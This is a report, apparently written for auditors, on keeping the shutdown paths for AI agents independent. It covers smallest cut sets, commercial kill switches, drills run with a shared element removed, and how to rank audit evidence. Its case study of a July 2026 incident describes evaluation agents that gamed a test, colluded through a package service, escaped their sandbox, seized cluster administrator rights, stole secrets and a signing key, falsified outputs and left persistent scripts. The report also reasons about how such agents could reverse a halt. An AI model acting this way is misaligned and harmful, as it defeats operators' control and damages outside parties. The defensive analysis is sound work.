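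SoundGate works only if every tool requests permission from it, so a tool that someone forgot to set up this way can bypass it. To prevent this, Khan configured the operating system to let the tools' processes connect only to SoundGate. Such a tool then failed with an error instead of acting unnoticed. These network rules don't cover shared files or memory, which needed separate restrictions.

Khan evaluated a system Khan had designed, and others have yet to show how well it works in large organisations. The system also can't recall an action after releasing it. The insurer could build the same checks into its tool gateway, since payments already pass through it. That would make the gateway stop more reliable, but it wouldn't add an independent shutdown path, because anyone who controlled the gateway could still release every action.

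### Coordinated shutdown

The full shutdown that Lu describes cancels tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It needs a controller that can find all the related work, using a record of everything each agent has started or delegated, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents must not be able to alter the record or the controller. The controller also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.

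If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The component that performed the shutdown must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, verification follows the stop to avoid delaying it. Lu also requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state before a restart.

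The design depends on complete records. If they have gaps, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. The controller may also be unable to undo changes the agent has already made to another organisation's systems.

Lu wrote about AI evaluations. If a company used the design in daily operation, several shutdown paths could also come to share the controller's account, because the controller needs power over the orchestrator, the schedules and the credentials. The insurer should let that account stop work but not restart it. Staff should also be able to terminate machines and block egress without the controller.

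### Are commercial kill switches several paths or one?

CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to CrowdStrike, an authorised administrator can stop a running agent, prevent it from relaunching on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company's network. The stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the machine where the agent runs. Buyers should check whether the stop works on the endpoint yet, because CrowdStrike (2026) had called the endpoint "the control point for AI agent security" two months before the launch. The block on relaunching covers only the machines the administrator selects, so a copy on another machine could still start.

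CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, exaggerates when he says in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI, among others.

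MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* says that to use the company's Agent Kill Switch, customers must run the gateway themselves and apply the kill-switch policy to every model proxy they want to protect. A model proxy is the part of the gateway that passes requests to a model. The switch might not stop an agent that uses a proxy without the policy.

An audit would normally count each product as one shutdown path, even if it offers several actions. CrowdStrike's three actions run through the same product, and the company promotes its "single lightweight-agent architecture", in which each machine runs one CrowdStrike program. Having three actions helps if one fails by accident, but an intruder who controls the console may be able to reverse them all. Operators can trigger MuleSoft's switch from its console, Slack, Microsoft Teams or an API. The alternatives help if the console is down,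 but every trigger leads to the same gateway.

Such a product can still improve the insurer's position, depending on how the insurer uses it. The table starts from the design with a separate agent issuer, counts only payments, and assumes that the product shares nothing else with the existing paths.

| Use of the product | Size of smallest cut set |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Added, with staff signing in through the identity provider | 4 |
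| Added, with its own login | 5 |
| Replaces the machine, egress and gateway stops, with its own login | 3 |
| Replaces the same three stops, with staff signing in through the identity provider | 2 |

Buying the product and retiring the older stops would therefore make the insurer easier to attack. Adding it with its own login would help, unless the cloud organisation that owns the machines could remove the product's software from them. In that case, the size would fall back from 5 to 4.

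MuleSoft also advertises a Restore command that returns an agent to its exact state before the stop. This is convenient after a false alarm, but it would also restore any malicious instruction stored in the agent's memory. It conflicts with Lu's requirement to review saved state. If one person can run the command alone, it also conflicts with the rule that two people should approve a restart. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to rehearse both a kill and a restore on an agent that isn't in production. A buyer should use that rehearsal to check whether the product can require a second approval.

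Critics have concentrated on detection. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compares a kill switch to a brake, because a driver still has to know when to press it. He argues that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Anthropic's monitoring results support his argument, as does a survey MuleSoft cites, in which fewer than half of 306 security chiefs could identify every AI agent in their organisations. MuleSoft's answer is to scan for agents, register them and give each a verified identity. This makes a precise stop possible but dependent on the registry and the identity system. For an agent missing from the registry, the insurer would need a broader halt, such as the egress block.

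### Evidence to request for tools, control and identity

As with token revocation, a console's report of success is weak evidence. Abak calls for separate evidence that each component received the command, applied it and had the intended effect. An observer counts as independent only if the component under test can't control the observer's authority or records, so a different service name or signing key isn't enough.

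| Evidence on tools | Finding that shows sharing |
|---|---|
| Every credential the agent can read or create | One works at an outside service without the gateway |
| The service's records matched against the gateway's log | A call appears only in the service's records |
| Accounts that can edit the gateway's rules, including through a repository | The agent or another path's operator holds one |
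| Logins for revoking keys at outside services | They use the gateway's identity provider |
| A test stop during a slow call and a queued payment | Staff need the stopped gateway or the revoked key to cancel the payment |

To test control access, the auditor should trigger the test stop while tools are running, because a stop between actions would not reveal the cancellation fault that Khan found.

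| Evidence on control | Finding that shows sharing |
|---|---|
| Accounts that can change the orchestrator, queue, flags, pipeline and monitor | One account can change two or more, or the agent can change any |
| A stop command sent while the agent's own software is frozen | The halt needs that software to respond |
| The record of delegated and scheduled work | An agent can alter it, or the verifier has no other source |
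| A test with the flag service and the monitor disconnected | Two halts fail together |
| A commercial kill switch's login, console and restore rights | They depend on an existing path, or one person can restore the agent |

Staff and agents reach both layers through their identities, so the auditor also needs evidence on those.

| Evidence on identity | Finding that shows sharing |
|---|---|
| The registry entry and credential issuer for each agent | Two agents use one account, or a key has no recorded issuer |
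| Logins and recovery routes of the people who revoke tokens | They depend on the provider that issues the agents' tokens |
| Effective permissions of the token issuer's administrators | One of them can also change the firewall, machines or gateway |
| A halt from each emergency account with the identity provider blocked | The login fails, or the account can no longer stop the agent |

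## Testing the separation and keeping it over time

Testing each shutdown path under normal conditions shows only that each path works. Suppose the retailer tests its stop command and its network block separately, and both work. The identity provider was running during both tests, so the results would have been the same whether or not both paths depended on it. To test independence, the retailer has to disable an element the paths may share and then try to halt the agent with the paths that remain.

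Tests with everything available are still worth running first. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several security chiefs tested a kill switch and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. These are anecdotes, but a path that fails such a test needs repair before anyone tests it with something unavailable.

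### Removing a suspected element

The first dependencies to remove are those in the audit's smallest cut sets. In most organisations, these are likely to be the identity provider, the main network and one well-known administrator.

To remove the identity provider, the drill leader signs every responder out and blocks their access to it. Otherwise an engineer with an open session could keep using a console for hours without noticing the outage. The block must also cover the consoles and scripts, which may fetch their own tokens from the provider. To remove the main network, responders work from outside the office without the company's VPN. To remove an administrator, the leader picks the person everyone would call. That person hands over her phone and takes no part in the drill.

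The agent should keep its access to whatever the drill takes away from the responders. If the insurer switched off its agent issuer completely, the agent's tokens would expire and the agent would stop without the responders doing anything, so a broken shutdown path could appear to work.

Removing an element tests what happens when it is lost, but not what an intruder could do by taking control of it. Removing the retailer's pipeline, for example, would only make the retailer's shutdowns more reliable. A tester who is given control of one element can check for this risk by trying to restart the agent or undo the block. The retailer should also leave a halted agent overnight to see whether the pipeline's nightly run switches it back on.

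The smallest cut set in the insurer's design with a separate agent issuer has four elements, so staff should be able to halt the agent after losing any three. The design's 12 elements form 220 combinations of three, which is too many to test. It is more practical to run five drills that each leave only one path working.

| Path left to work alone | Elements removed |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator stop | Agent issuer, machine console, firewall console |
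| Token revocation | Identity provider, machine console, firewall console |
| Machine termination | Identity provider, agent issuer, firewall console |
| Egress block | Identity provider, agent issuer, machine console |
| Tool-gateway stop | Orchestrator, revocation script, machine console, firewall console |

The insurer should start by removing one element at a time, because a failure is easier to trace when only one is missing. In later rounds it can remove different elements, such as a cloud organisation instead of a console.

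### A plan for one drill

| Part of the plan | What the insurer might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | A test copy of the claims agent that uses the real consoles and access rules but pays a dummy provider |
| Element removed | The identity provider, for responders and every part of the shutdown paths, but not for the agent |
| Starting conditions | Responders signed out; agent tokens newly issued; a slow call, a queued payment, a sub-agent and a scheduled task under way |
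| Who knows in advance | The drill leader, the person who can restore the provider, and an observer from outside the operating team |
| Limits | End after 60 minutes, or immediately if a real emergency begins or the agent reaches a real customer |
| Measurements | The five described below |
| Restoration | Reconnect the provider, remove temporary accounts and rules, compare all settings with a copy made beforehand, then restart with two approvals |

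A shutdown test should begin while the agent is working, because an idle agent is easy to stop. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes asking a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending vendor notification and a pending account update, and having an operator withdraw permission halfway through. He also wants operators to test revocation before a credential's scheduled expiry. If they revoke it only a minute before it expires, they can't tell whether revocation or expiry ended the agent's access.

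A test copy may also differ from the real agent in ways nobody recorded, so the insurer should run some drills on the real agent at a quiet hour, with staff ready to settle claims by hand. These drills would also show whether the business can continue without the agent, an ability that Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says defence organisations should demonstrate.

The first drill can be announced, so that staff learn the procedure. After that, responders should know that drills happen but not when, because an engineer who expects one will have her laptop open and the instructions in front of her. Everyone needs an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency".

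The insurer should keep the drill secret from the agent too. Lu warns that a capable agent may recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, and recommends collecting observations through a one-way channel and keeping the findings out of any storage the agent can read. The insurer should also keep the drill plan out of such storage, since it could easily end up in a calendar or ticket that the agent has permission to search.

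Restoring the system after a drill needs as much care as halting it, because a temporary account that an observer keeps afterward can become a new shared element. According to The Vanguard USA, the US practices of October 2026 say that before restarting agents, operators should confirm that monitors, logging, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work.

### What to measure

| Measurement | How to take it | Mistake to avoid |
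|---|---|---|
| Time to first effect | From the alert to the first call that a service refuses | Starting the clock at the stop command |
| Time to full stop | From the alert to the last effect of any related work | Reporting only an average |
| Work still running | A search for processes, jobs, sub-agents and timers, repeated after the longest retry or schedule interval | Searching once, straight after the stop |
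| Credentials still accepted | A harmless call to every service with each of the test agent's credentials | Trying only the credential that staff revoked |
| Outside confirmation | The name and evidence of someone outside the operating team who checked the result | Accepting the team's own dashboard |

An OpenAI incident in September 2026 illustrates why timing should start at the alert. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop that staff expected didn't happen, and they were unsure whether to end the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

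On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that its inference engines, the software that runs its models, check with before answering each request from a research job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's definition of the 35-second maximum as the time from when Control Room receives a stop instruction until the job can make no further progress. That is a useful measurement of one component, but if staff again spent two hours deciding, the full delay could reach two hours and 35 seconds. Monitors can also send the instruction automatically, which would remove most of the delay if it works, though staff had expected an automatic stop in September too.

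A research program can make "no further progress" without fully stopping. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program may keep running after it loses access to model output, so a drill should also look for scripts that are still active.

SimSpace's *Establishing Governance Standards for AI Agent Deployment Decisions*, a vendor's article, recommends timing how long people take to acknowledge an alert, isolate credentials and complete the shutdown. It uses the mean time for acknowledgement, which can hide the worst case. For example, nine drills of five minutes and one of four hours average 28.5 minutes. The insurer should report the slowest result and compare it with the damage the agent could do in that time. Eurasia Review reports that AISI ended its July test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.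 That may be fast enough for an agent that drafts letters but too slow for one that pays claims.

Outside confirmation that a shutdown worked guards against a console that reports success too early. In a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review, a military logistics system acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments while a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Someone reading that service's records would see those changes.

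### Stand-down drills with groups of agents

A November 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems. Under the proposal, the drill must be run while agents work as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together. The article cites the July incident, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another. It names no author or earlier publication and reports no results from such a drill.

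Testing agents in groups makes sense because they can share a queue, leave each other instructions or restart each other's tasks, and none of this happens when only one agent is running. The insurer could give its claims agent, document reader and translation agent a joint task and stop only the claims agent. The observer would check whether either of the others finishes the claims agent's work or creates a replacement for it. In a second run, staff would stop all three and measure how long any of them continues to have an effect.

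The article also says that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. This relies too much on obedience. An agent that obeys in a drill may not obey in an emergency, which is why the stop mechanism should be outside the agent's software. Organisations also can't be completely sure that an agent will obey. Tsipursky's version is more practical because successful tests justify carefully expanding what an agent may do, and a failed test requires a repair before any expansion.

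A stand-down drill run with every system available tests whether the stop works, but not whether it is independent. The insurer should therefore repeat the group drill without the identity provider.

### What thirty successful drills prove

Suppose a shutdown path fails on a fraction p of drills, independently each time. The chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

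(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 30 drills, p is 0.095, so 30 successes in a row rule out failure rates above about 10%. A path that fails one time in twenty would still pass all 30 drills about 21% of the time.

| Drills, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 5 | 45% | 5 months |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
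| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 years |
| 299 | 1.0% | 25 years |

If more than about 20 drills all succeed, 3 divided by the number of drills is a good estimate of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. One failure in 30 drills raises the bound to about 15%.

Few organisations will run 299 drills by hand. An automatic nightly drill on a test agent would reach that number in ten months, but it would test only the software and not the engineer who has to wake up, find her hardware key and decide what to do.

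The calculation also assumes that the drills are a fair sample of the conditions in real emergencies. Suppose one real emergency in five coincides with an outage of the identity provider, but the insurer ran all 30 drills with the provider working. The drills limit the failure rate to 9.5% in four fifths of emergencies and provide no information about the rest. If the path always fails without the provider, the overall failure rate could be as high as

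0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.276, or about 28%.

Repeating a drill adds less information than changing the conditions. If the insurer runs 30 drills, six under each of five conditions, and the conditions alone determine whether the halt works, it has only five independent results and the bound is 45%. With time for twelve drills a year, it would learn more from using twelve different combinations of missing elements, staff and times of day than from running them all on weekday mornings.

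Old results also lose value when the system changes. Lu suggests that teams reuse earlier evidence about a control and concentrate new checks on what is different. This is reasonable for a new model behind an unchanged firewall, but riskier after a change to logins or pipelines, which can affect paths nobody meant to change. Like the beta-factor model, these percentages do not apply to an intruder.

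### How separation decays

Separation usually disappears through ordinary administration. The table shows how changes accumulate at the insurer over an invented year, starting from the design with a separate agent issuer. It again counts only payments.

| Change | Example of a smallest cut set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identity provider, agent issuer, machine console, firewall console | 4 |
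| A machine administrator covers for a firewall administrator on leave and keeps both logins | Identity provider, agent issuer, that administrator | 3 |
| The finance department puts both cloud organisations under one owner account | Identity provider, agent issuer, owner account | 3 |
| A new pipeline installs settings for the identity provider and the agent issuer | Pipeline, owner account | 2 |
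| The company that runs the pipeline also takes over maintenance of the machines and the firewall | That company | 1 |

The administrator's case combines a role change with a temporary grant. Excess access can go unnoticed because, unlike missing access, it doesn't stop anyone's work. The merged owner account doesn't change the size because the administrator can already defeat the same two paths. But after the merge, withdrawing her extra login would no longer restore the original four.

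The supplier change is the hardest to see from inside the company because no employee's permissions changed, and each contract might look sensible to the department that signed it. A similar problem would arise if one of the insurer's suppliers bought another and moved both support teams to the same login.

Retired agents also leave access behind. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix calls leftover permissions and system access "latent vulnerabilities". He recommends reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, though that could miss a task that runs once a quarter. He also advises deactivating an agent without fully removing it, so staff can bring it back quickly. The insurer can keep the agent's prompts and settings, but it should revoke the credentials and treat bringing the agent back as a restart that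 needs two approvals.

### Controls that keep the paths apart

If the insurer's target was 3, the automatic check on the size of the smallest cut set would have rejected the new pipeline and the supplier change. The check should also reject a change that adds one element to two paths, even if the size stays the same, because a check on size alone would have accepted the merged owner account. The rejection message should list the element and the paths so the engineer can see what to change.

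If the check can't get the data it needs, the change should wait. But an emergency stop should never have to wait for the check.

People can also change settings by hand without going through the check, so software should compare the live settings with the recorded ones every day. OpenAI does something similar for Control Room. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, agents and scripts continuously search OpenAI's infrastructure for inference engines that someone has launched without the control, by mistake or on purpose.

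Some exceptions will be necessary, such as cover for an administrator on leave. Each should end automatically on a fixed date, and someone other than its holder should approve any renewal. The same applies to agents, a point made in the Cyber Daily headline *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*. An expiry should not be able to remove the last person who can trigger a halt. The software should warn the organisation well before that would happen, and someone should then appoint a replacement.

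Access reviews catch what the automatic check doesn't cover. Many organisations ask each system's owner to confirm that system's list of users. The firewall's owner would approve the covering administrator's name, since she does administer the firewall, and the machines' owner would do the same. A reviewer looking for shared elements should compare the lists for two shutdown paths to find names that appear on both.

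SANS, a security training organisation, suggests a quick exercise that also works as a spot check. The reviewer picks a service account at random, asks staff what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach, and times how long they take to answer. SANS also asks when the organisation last replaced all its credentials in practice, not just on paper. If staff need a week to find out what one account can reach, they are unlikely to notice when it gains power over a second shutdown path.

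A company should review access as soon as someone leaves or changes jobs. It usually disables the account of someone who leaves, but someone who changes jobs may keep their old access while gaining new access. The review should remove the old access on the day of the move and check that enough people can still trigger each halt. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent* observes that companies have often deployed agents without the procedures they use when employees join, move or leave. Acora sells technology services, but its advice is sensible here. An agent moved from drafting letters to paying claims needs the same review as a clerk who changes departments.

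### Ranking audit evidence

The table ranks evidence of separation from weakest to strongest.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | A policy document | What the organisation intends |
| 2 | A statement from the operator or supplier | What someone believes and is willing to sign |
| 3 | A record of a halt in normal conditions | One path worked with everything available |
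| 4 | Settings and effective permissions that the auditor extracts | Who could defeat each path that day, in the systems covered |
| 5 | The operating team's record of a drill with an element removed | The remaining paths worked, if the record is accurate |
| 6 (strongest) | A drill the auditor observes, with an element the auditor chose | The remaining paths worked without that element |

A successful halt is weaker evidence of independence than a list of permissions, because the list can show what the shutdown paths share, while a halt would succeed whether or not they share anything. The auditor should choose which element to disable in a drill, because the operating team will tend to pick one it has already prepared for. Even a drill the auditor observes tests only a few elements on one day, so the auditor still needs the list of permissions to look for ways an intruder could reverse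 a halt.

By this ranking, the public evidence for Control Room counts as a supplier's statement. Clubic notes that no independent body has published a verification of the 35-second limit or the system's reliability. CIOL adds that OpenAI has given no figures on how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how often false alerts caused a stop.

An observed drill could provide much better evidence. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the inference engines refuse every request if Control Room becomes unavailable. An auditor could disconnect a few test engines from Control Room and check whether they refuse every request. The auditor could then let a tester make Control Room approve everything, and ask staff to stop a job by another path.

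### One finding from observation to repair

Suppose an auditor watches the insurer carry out the drill planned above. Token revocation, machine termination and the egress block should all still work without the identity provider, but only token revocation does. The auditor might write the finding as follows.

| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Observation | With the identity provider blocked, responders could not terminate the test agent's machines or block its traffic within 60 minutes. Token revocation took full effect after 9 minutes. |
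| Evidence | The auditor's notes, error messages from both consoles and the dummy payment provider's log |
| Shared elements | Both consoles reject any change without a ticket number. Staff can open a ticket only by signing in through the identity provider. |
| Effect | The smallest cut set has 2 elements, down from 4 and below the target of 3. Capturing the identity provider and the agent issuer defeats all five paths. |
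| Cause | In March the insurer began requiring a ticket for every change. The automatic check does not read the consoles' rules. |
| Required repair | Let the stop-only accounts halt the agent without a ticket, and record the reason within a day. Keep the ticket requirement for restarts and for removing a block. Add the consoles' rules to the automatic check. |
| Until the repair | Limit the agent to small payments |
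| Retest | Repeat the drill with the provider blocked. Someone outside both console teams closes the finding only if both halts work within the time limit. |

The drill exposed the problem because responders had to complete the halt, and the consoles required a ticket only after sign-in. A review of accounts alone would have missed this because the separate logins worked.

Dropping the ticket requirement for stops restores the smallest cut set to its original size of 4 and costs less than giving the ticket system its own login. The insurer might prefer to add the login and keep the new rule. That would raise the smallest cut set to 3, which meets the target, but both halts would still fail whenever the ticket system was down.

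## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI's responders had to halt agents that had become administrators of the systems they were running on, whereas the agent in the insurer's drill held only its usual permissions. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes which privileges the agents gained and how the company stopped them.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared package service, which supplies software to research machines, to leave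 each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

### What the agents came to control

The privileges relevant to shutdown are those the agents gained inside OpenAI. On 26 June, agents became administrators of the package service and created accounts there that would outlast their runs. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, but by 13 July agents had administrator access to the new version too.

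On 19 July, agents also became administrators of the cluster that ran the sandboxes. They obtained tokens for the secrets vault, the cloud identity service and the build platform, which tests and installs software. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

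In a talk at a security conference, OpenAI named service accounts with excessive permissions as one of the weaknesses (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A list of assigned permissions does not show this kind of access. The agents started with a shared credential for installing packages, and its description would not have suggested a route to the cluster.

### Which halts the agents could have defeated

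The middle column of the table comes from OpenAI's report. The right-hand column is inference.

| Layer | What the agents held or did | Halt they might have reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Administered the cluster and created privileged containers | Terminating their containers or draining the cluster |
| Identity | Held tokens for the cloud identity and secrets services | Revoking their credentials |
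| Network | Created public entry points | A block set within the same cloud environment |
| Tool | Administered the package service | Refusing their calls to that service |
| Control | Held build-platform tokens and replaced a session in the test environment | Disabling the evaluation through its settings |

How far this inference holds depends on what the tokens allowed. OpenAI says that agents tested the tokens for the identity service, but doesn't say what they found. A token that can only list accounts can't restore a disabled account. If the tokens allowed changes, the agents could have reversed a halt at every layer within that environment.

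Responders could probably still have stopped the agents by cutting off the model's output, unless one of the 956 secrets gave the agents access to the service that runs the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the captured cluster as supporting the virtual machines in which agents act, and neither document reports that agents controlled the service that runs the models. OpenAI hasn't published a list of its shutdown paths, so an outsider can't calculate the smallest cut set.

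The stolen sensor credentials could have affected what triggers a halt. Agents read them more than two and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert on 19 July, too late to suppress it. The agents might have been able to suppress a later alert, but OpenAI doesn't report that they tried.

### No recorded attempt to obstruct the shutdown

OpenAI's report doesn't record any attempt by the agents to block, delay or reverse the shutdown. It does describe models trying to erase or falsify their outputs and logs, but finds that they were mostly trying to deceive the automated grader and made little effort to thwart human reviewers.

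According to the timetable, containers and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI doesn't identify who deleted them. If an agent did, it may have been cleaning up or hiding evidence of its activity, but neither would have kept the agents running.

The outside investigation can't settle whether OpenAI's shutdown paths were independent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but their scope ended at 13 July and excluded both the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's response.

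They did find agents preparing work that would continue after their own runs ended. Some left scripts that waited for the grader to open a certain file and then posted details about the grader to the message board. Others tracked the frequent resets of their virtual machines and looked for ways to limit the disruption. These agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the same techniques could help an agent's work survive a deliberate halt. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the message board and adopted methods that the earlier agents had left there, so ending the earlier runs hadn't removed what those agents had learned.

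Wijk and colleagues also found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests. OpenAI says that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both claims could be true if the logs accurately recorded false results. A false result could still mislead a monitor, although the steps an agent took to set up the falsification remained visible.

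Two members of the US Congress have questioned whether OpenAI's account is complete. Representative Casar complains that the company failed to release the logs he requested. Senator Blumenthal (2026) alleges that the agents tried more widely to evade safeguards, and refers to reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing. Their letters don't show that an agent resisted shutdown. But without the logs, the claim that none did rests on OpenAI's own statement, which is weak audit evidence.

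The incident is strong evidence that agents can gain privileges that would help them defeat a shutdown, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's shutdown paths would work if agents used those privileges to resist.

### From the first warning to the last checkpoint

OpenAI had two chances to stop the activity before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June its monitoring tool detected unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, although agents had become administrators of the service the day before.

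The second chance came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. The leaders of the July response didn't know that the message board was significant, although another team had seen agents using it in late May.

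The first lasting block came from outside OpenAI, when Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's next alert.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual requests involving the package service's identities |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents have stolen build-platform tokens and read 956 secrets |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents control a machine beneath the package service |
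| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, first hours | Responders terminate six agent-created pods (groups of containers), disable 311 repositories used for messages and remove 22 agent-created administrator accounts |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from starting and initially denies all outgoing network access to sandboxed research workloads |
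| By 23 July | Staff report that all workloads of the model family have shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further checkpoint of the same family |

Agents read the secrets and took over the machine during the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first stop. Responders didn't immediately connect the alert with ExploitGym, so a button that stopped only ExploitGym would not have helped until they did. Blocking outgoing traffic from every sandbox would not have required them to identify the evaluation first, but it would have interrupted legitimate research and left the agents active inside the network.

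### Missing copies and stolen keys

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The one OpenAI shut down on 29 July had low traffic, which may explain why staff missed it. The report that every workload in the family had shut down was wrong for up to six days. OpenAI (2026) had already publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

The stop on 25 July also suggests that the earlier report was incomplete, although the two may have covered different kinds of work. In Zhu and Wang's terms, the verdict on 23 July should have been "indeterminate". A search for active workloads finds the busiest copies first. To find the less active ones, an organisation should list every stored checkpoint, then every service that can load it, and confirm that each service has stopped. OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed available copies from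 their original locations.

An inventory of OpenAI's own machines would also have missed what the agents left elsewhere. They had put a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, and had stored files in an outside user's account. OpenAI could stop the agents from issuing new commands, but only Hugging Face could remove the program from its servers.

The agents' access also survived through a stolen signing key. On 13 July, agents copied the key that the package service used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the key material in storage that anyone on the service could read and used it to create a new administrator token. This did not require the first agents to keep a program running or preserve an account.

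The rebuild of 5 and 6 July came before this theft, so the incident shows how keeping an old key could make a rebuild fail, but it is not an example of that happening. If responders replaced the machines but kept the signing key, the new service would accept tokens made by whoever had stolen the key. Removing the 22 administrator accounts would not necessarily cancel those tokens. Waiting for tokens to expire was also impractical, since some that agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year.

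A rebuild should therefore start with new signing keys and storage that responders have checked or emptied. Before reconnecting the service, someone should present a token signed with the old key and confirm that the service refuses it. In its second response, OpenAI blocked research workloads from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. It also began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

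### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that organisations need several overlapping controls for each security objective, all independent of one another, and advises them to assume that models may attack the control systems themselves. This supports separating shutdown paths, but OpenAI doesn't specify which elements its own controls may share or which threats they must survive together.

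| Change | Position on 26 August | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster | OpenAI was introducing them | Whether a cluster administrator can change both |
| Network boundaries that workloads can't alter | OpenAI was strengthening them | Whether the build platform can change them |
| Company-wide tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development | Who can restart what the tools have stopped |
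| A pause unless paged staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force for the most severe alerts | How often staff meet the limit |
| Automatic termination if paged staff don't respond | In development | Whether it works when the monitor fails |
| Clearer rights to pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration | In development | Whether one person can approve a restart alone |

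The two network layers need particular scrutiny because agents administered a whole cluster in July. If the cluster's administrators control both layers, an agent with the same privileges could remove both. OpenAI says its new controls should leave few, if any, routes out even if an entire cluster is compromised. A tester with cluster administrator privileges could check this by trying to open a route out.

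If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the activity at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. This assumes that the alert counted as severe and that staff knew what to pause. OpenAI also allows its monitors up to 30 minutes to notify staff, so the two periods together could last an hour.

The rule would have made more difference on 27 June. Staff had confirmed that the scanning was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the run. But people don't always follow rules, as the slow manual stop in September suggests. Automatic termination would address that problem if it also applied when staff respond but can't decide. OpenAI has described it only for cases where staff don't respond.

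OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved these monitors using lessons from the incident, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different attack. The monitors weren't running on the July evaluations, so extending them to those evaluations is a clear improvement, even if their accuracy remains uncertain.

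### Whether a company-wide halt tool adds a path

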